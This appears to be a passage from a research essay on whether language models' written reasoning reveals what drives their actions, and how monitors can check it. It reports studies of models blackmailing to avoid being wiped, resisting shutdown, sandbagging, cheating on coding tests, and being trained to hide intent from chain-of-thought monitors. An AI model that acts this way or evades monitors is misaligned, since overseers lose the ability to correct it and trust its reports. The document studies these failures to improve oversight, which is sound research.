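In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction, so that the model ignores or overwrites it. Models rarely report noticing such text. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open-weight models in half the cases and asked the models whether anyone had changed it. The models usually did only slightly better than chance even when warned of possible changes, and no better than chance without the warning.

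Editing a model's reasoning can still change how the model uses it, even if the model doesn't report the edit. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers step by step, then changed a digit in one of the steps. The next number followed the altered digit in only 21.1 percent of cases. The researchers then held fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each part of the preceding text. With patterns from unedited runs, the model followed the altered digit 73.3 percent of the time, but with patterns from edited runs, only 14.7 percent. The model had apparently relied on this step until the researchers edited it. This was one of the clearest cases among the steps they tested, and the task was simple arithmetic.

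If a handwritten mistake left the answer unchanged in an older edit test, that is therefore weak evidence that the original reasoning had no effect. But off-policy text can also have a large effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave their maze agent most of the reasoning from another decision, in 68.9 percent of cases it chose the move that this reasoning had originally led to. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model choosing between actions in a simulated household followed a planted false argument in 81.75 percent of 400 cases. More training lowered this to 28.25 percent. Both kinds of text favored a specific action, while most of the sentences in the blackmail experiment only raised a doubt or a question. The maze agent also had to choose immediately, whereas the blackmailing models could keep reasoning and recover.

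### Influence spread over many sentences

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study hidden influences. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint increased how often the model chose that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one run in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

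They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer generally became more common as they added more sentences, usually without a sudden jump at any one. The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted runs.

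Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check, so the reasoning is genuine but skewed. They contrast this with a model that picks the answer first and then invents an argument. The gradual rise doesn't show which account is right, because an invented argument would also become more persuasive as it went on.

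As in other hint tests, chance may explain some of the 40 runs. If a model gave the wrong answer 30 percent of the time without a hint and 45 percent with one, two thirds of the wrong answers in hinted runs would probably have occurred without the hint. Transplanting reasoning from unhinted runs that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the increase is due to the hint.

A 2026 blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, repeats the experiment by giving the same reasoning to two smaller models. The effect carried over to other model families, as the title indicates, so the reasoning can apparently influence a model that neither wrote it nor saw the hint.

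In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant for a technology position. The resume stayed the same, but the name suggested a Black or White man or woman. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of a group of similar sentences as the average change in the chance of a yes:

*effect* = average of [P(*yes* | *reasoning including the sentence*) − P(*yes* | *reasoning before it*)]

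For one resume, the chance of an interview fell by 5.9 percentage points when the model noted that the applicant was bilingual. For another, the chance rose by 7.5 points when the model wrote that the question was only whether to interview him. The model wrote some sentences more often for Black women and others more often for White men. On average, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision. That figure comes from a regression, not from resampling, so some of the sentences may have reflected a decision that was already forming.

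In the same experiment, when the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99 percent of the time. A say-do check would count this as nearly perfect agreement, but the sentence had almost no effect on the answer because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

### A motive that need not be written

If a hint can act through many small choices, so can a tendency toward self-preservation. It could make the model dwell on the deadline, search for leverage and favor drastic plans without relying on any sentence about survival, so deleting those sentences one at a time would not reveal its effect.

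The survival motive could also remain in the text after a sentence is deleted. The emails about the wipe are still in the prompt, and an earlier remark about survival would stay in place because the stricter importance measure checks only text from the deleted sentence onward. A plan to threaten Kyle "unless he cancels the wipe" also has survival as its purpose, though the researchers give it as an example of a plan, not of self-preservation. The importance of plans is therefore compatible with a survival motive.

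Macar and colleagues suggest that survival sentences work more like rationalizations than causes. The evidence that these sentences aren't causes is stronger than the evidence that they are rationalizations. A hungry person who says "I'm hungry" on the way to the kitchen would go there without saying it, but the remark is still true.

In their discussion, Macar and colleagues say that their null result is suggestive but isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. They consider it suggestive because a model facing a complicated situation often has to write down its goals to reason with them. That argument is weaker here, since the emails state the threat to Alex plainly and the model can use that information without repeating it. In the conference abstract of *Thought Branches*, they go further and conclude that survival sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail".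 That is reasonable as a conclusion about the sentences, but self-preservation may still have been a motive.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides evidence that an internal state can affect behavior without appearing in the text. The paper identifies patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with particular emotions. An early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the calm pattern lowered it. On impossible coding tasks, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical.

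Desperation is not the same as a wish to survive, and this was a different model from the four in *Thought Branches*. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 also rarely blackmails anyone. But the experiment shows why reading a transcript, or even deleting sentences from it, can miss part of what drives an action. *AM-Bench* (2026) has the same limit. It scores an agent's reasoning separately from its behavior by asking four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent shows awareness of an opportunity to misbehave. These questions can identify agents that act without apparently understanding their situation, but a typical blackmail transcript would probably show full awareness and a coherent justification, whether or not that justification affected what the agent did.

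Changing the situation tests a motive more directly. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a task in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished, and they concluded that the model had been trying to finish what it took to be its main task. A strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance even after the change, though a weak one might have given way to the clearer instruction. Resistance also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models.

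However, the thirteen models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules. Because changes to a prompt can affect behavior in unexpected ways, one change of wording is not enough to identify a motive.

In the blackmail scenario, an experimenter could keep the affair and Kyle's authority but change what Alex stands to lose. In one version, Alex would stay in service but have to follow the new priorities. In another, the firm would erase Alex, but its replacement would continue the same work. If the models still blackmailed Kyle in the first version but not in the second, protecting their assigned work would explain the threats better than survival would. The opposite result would make survival the better explanation, even if deleting every sentence about survival had made no difference.

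## When stated intentions are useful evidence

In the blackmail runs, the sentences about survival revealed little about what caused the threat. The plan to email Kyle was more useful, because a supervisor who read it in time could have blocked the email without knowing the motive. If an agent's stated decisions reliably match its actions, they are direct evidence of what it will do next, even if every reason it gives is false.

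### Predicting the next action

Suppose a coding agent has written "I will delete the old database" in 200 similar runs and then deleted it in 196 of them. If the agent writes this again, a supervisor should expect a deletion with about 98 percent probability. This estimate holds only while new runs resemble the old ones, and it helps only if someone reads the sentence before the agent issues the command. Bouzenia and Pradel's software agents would suit this kind of supervision because their actions rarely departed from their stated thoughts.

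An agent's true reason for an action should help a reader predict what the agent does when conditions change. If the agent deletes the database because it has confirmed that a copy exists, it should stop when the copy is missing. But if it is really acting on an instruction to free up disk space, it may delete the database anyway.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations this way. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about another patient who differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

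*gain* = (*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, the gain would be 20 percent, because they would have removed a fifth of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is decent evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about how that particular model decides.

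But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The first answer fits the stated principle, so the inconsistency shows only in the second case.

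A false reason can also predict an agent's actions well if it usually occurs together with the true one. If an agent rejects applicants for being young but cites their lack of experience, readers could still predict its next decision fairly well, because young applicants tend to have less experience. To tell which reason the agent acts on, an experimenter would need to test it on an older applicant with little experience or a young one with a lot.

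### Plans that are hard to match by chance

An unusual plan with several steps is more informative than a promise to do something routine. Suppose the agent with the outdated date library writes that it will install version 2.8 instead of the newest release, clear the stored build files, rebuild, and then run only the calendar tests. It then does exactly that, although it took these steps in only 1 in 20 comparable runs where it stated no plan.

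The table compares four explanations for why the agent's actions matched its plan. All four are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, and under each of the last three, the agent is assumed to match its plan 95 percent of the time.

| Account | Chance of a match | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match is a coincidence | 5% | 25% | 2% |
| The stated reasons led to the plan and the plan to the actions | 95% | 25% | 33% |
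| The project's instructions produced both the words and the actions | 95% | 25% | 33% |
| The agent settled on the steps first and then wrote reasons for them | 95% | 25% | 33% |

A second match of this kind in a separate run would lower the probability of coincidence to below 0.1 percent. The other three accounts would remain equally likely, because a match is equally probable under each of them. A match with a detailed plan is therefore strong evidence that words and actions are connected, but it can't show how. The 1-in-20 figure depends on strict scoring.

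Conditional plans allow a further test. An agent might write, "If the patch fails, I will restore the backup." If the patch works, the run shows almost nothing about whether the agent would have restored the backup after a failure. An experimenter can save the state of the run before the patch and continue from there twice, making the patch succeed once and fail once. An agent that restores the backup only after the failure has correctly described how it responds to the result. An agent that always restores the backup fails the test, even though it would look reliable in a run where the patch failed.

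Standing instructions could still explain both the promise and the action, so the experimenter should also remove them and repeat both versions.

### When a task requires written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger argument for trusting what agents write during difficult work, based on the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. For each piece of text, a Transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, from the first to the last. Results from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory.

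The second part of the argument is that people can usually understand this text. Models learn from human writing first and tend to use words in the ordinary way, though their architecture doesn't force them to. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between needing to reason in writing and merely tending to. A tendency is useful to a supervisor while it lasts, but training or a change in the situation could remove it.

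In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-managing agent, Qwen3-8B apparently needed written reasoning to work out the current state of a lock. When a lock had switched since the start of the run and the model had to act without reasoning, it usually went by the outdated setting. It moved the file that was now locked in 17 pairs of prompts and the one that was now unlocked in only 4.

However, a task can require written reasoning without requiring the model to write down everything that influences its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this with medical diagnoses in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They describe an earlier argument by Emmons and colleagues that the known failures came from tasks a model could do without written reasoning, where it could invent reasons for an answer it already had. Bürger and colleagues therefore used only cases where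 the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning.

They then removed one fact at a time from the patient's record and compared how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis:

*minimum share influenced* = (*correct with the fact* − *correct without it*) / *correct with the fact*

If the model was right 50 percent of the time when the record gave the patient's sex and 40 percent when it didn't, the sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers. For Qwen3-8B on thyroid cases, this minimum share averaged 19 percent for the patient's sex and 24 percent for a record entry called "query on thyroxine", but the model's reasoning almost never treated either as a factor. The averages cover only cases where removing the fact changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points, so they don't describe thyroid cases in general.

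The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry must have influenced the diagnosis mostly by slanting reasoning that never acknowledged them, much like the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues describe. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead used the reasoning for other parts of the diagnosis and considered such facts only at the end. They took reasoning written without each fact and inserted the fact into the prompt once the model had settled on an answer. This had only about 7 percent of the original effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry.

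An agent's need to reason in writing is therefore a better reason to trust its stated plans than its stated motives. An agent that must coordinate changes to six files probably has to write down which files to change and in what order. But a promised bonus can make it favor a shortcut at several points without the agent having to mention the bonus. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to show up in the text if processing it takes many consecutive steps. They have not tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

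### Monitorability

Researchers who want to supervise agents often measure *monitorability* instead of faithfulness. Bürger and colleagues define it, following Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor is usually another language model. The property may be what the agent did, how it did it or what influenced it, so monitorability can cover both of the questions above.

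Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without ever writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning omits a step, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can follow the rest.

Conversely, a monitor may misjudge text that contains all the necessary information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models some code, a smaller model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer. The three models then voted on whether the smaller model had analyzed security flaws correctly. Their votes put 42 percent of 59 analyses in the right category (correct, partly correct or incorrect), while always choosing "correct" would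 have scored 53 percent. In one case, they accepted a claim that hidden characters in a piece of text would overflow the computer's memory, which a human expert recognized as impossible.

Li and colleagues also looked for evidence that this reasoning was faithful. When they suppressed an internal pattern linked to identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the pattern influenced the verdict, but it doesn't establish that the written analysis was faithful. The experiment is better evidence that monitors can fail even when they have all the relevant information.

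In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the researchers added a hint. A simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the reasoning was useful. A fair test has to compare monitors that can read the reasoning with monitors that can't.

The tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025 make this comparison. A model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. One monitor sees only the reasoning, another only the actions and outputs, and a third sees both. Some tests ask whether a hint changed the answer, others which steps the model took to solve a problem, and others whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a programming task. The score multiplies two rates:

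*score* = *share of real cases detected* × *share of other cases cleared*

A monitor that detected 80 percent of cheating and cleared 90 percent of honest work would score 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score 0.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and scores generally rose as models wrote more. This is the best evidence that reasoning helps a reader predict behavior, and it holds even if the reasoning is incomplete. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing.

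On some tests, Astra remained less monitorable even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to these questions still acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. In Young's hint tests, by contrast, models acknowledged the hints far more often in their thinking than in their answers, so a supervisor should read both the reasoning and the final answers.

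Measuring monitorability is harder when the behavior is rare. In one of OpenAI's training runs, monitors seemed to get worse at spotting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and that chance differences between samples had made ordinary mistakes look deliberate. When they used some samples to select questions and others to calculate the score, too few questions qualified for a reliable result.

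Harder tasks don't guarantee higher scores either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that scores fell as logic puzzles got larger, although larger puzzles may also be harder for a monitor to follow. Whether the relevant information has to enter the reasoning seems to matter more. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitorability in an experiment called MonitorBench was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps before it.

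### Short tasks and trained appearances

Deleting a file takes one command and little thought, so an agent may do it without writing anything relevant first. Models can do more and more tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured how well models answer questions without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes, and this length has doubled about every year since 2019 for frontier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, with a possible range from 8 minutes to an hour.

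A newer model may therefore not need to write out its plan for a task that an older model had to plan in writing. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task required. The argument from necessity still seems to hold for hard tasks, though for fewer of them than with older models.

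Training can also change how much the text reveals. OpenAI warned in 2025 that if developers strongly supervise the chain of thought, models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. As with rewards for consistency, a model can earn a reward for harmless-looking reasoning by changing only what it writes.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small programming model to pass the visible tests and avoid suspicion from a monitor that read its reasoning. The resulting model wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones 86.3 percent of the time, and the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of these cases.

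The researchers then trained the model further with a reward for reasoning that identifies its own output:

*reward* = [log P(*output* | *own reasoning*) − log *average* P(*output* | *sampled reasoning*)] / *output length*

The average covers all the reasoning the model wrote for the same prompt. Generic text that would fit any of the outputs earns nothing. With a limit on how far the model could change its actions after a given piece of reasoning, cheating fell to 26.6 percent. The monitor caught 37.4 percent of the remaining cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of the other solutions. Without that limit, it caught 54.5 percent of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1 percent of the other solutions.

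This reward makes text better at predicting outputs. A precise plan could earn the same reward whether the reason given for it is true or invented, so the training should do more to help readers predict what an agent will do than understand why.

Training for brevity can do less harm. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-120b for shorter reasoning, its average monitorability on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The score combined two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), one of whether people can understand the text and one of whether it covers the reasoning needed for the answer. Further training recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length.

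Training pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't always cause measurable harm. OpenAI accidentally let its graders see the reasoning during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, which reviewed the analysis, mostly agreed and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake with some of its models. A developer's record of what it rewarded in training is therefore useful to anyone who relies on a model's stated intentions.

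### Choosing a check

The right check depends on whether a supervisor wants to predict the agent's next action or explain it. In the table, "pass" means the result favors the agent's account.

| Check | What it needs | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: the action matches the stated decision | A transcript and a clear scoring rule | In similar runs, stated decisions are a good guide to the next action | Whether the agent would have acted the same way in silence, and why it acted |
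| ΔP: the action is more common after the statement | Many comparable runs with and without the statement | The statement carries information about the action | Whether a shared cause produced both |
| Omission: the action becomes less common when the agent can't write the statement | Control over what the agent writes, with the same prompt | Writing the statement contributes to the action | Whether the stated reason is true |
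| Edit: the action follows the altered text | Access to the reasoning before the agent acts | The action depends on the written text | Whether the original words had as much effect, and why the agent wrote them |
| Resampling: outcomes change when an idea stays out of the text | Many new continuations from the same point | The written idea helps produce the outcome | Influences in the prompt or spread over many sentences |
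| Hint: the agent acknowledges a planted influence that changed its action | Runs with and without the hint, and a reliable judge | The agent reports this kind of influence when it acts on it | Influences that nobody planted, and whether the hint worked as described |
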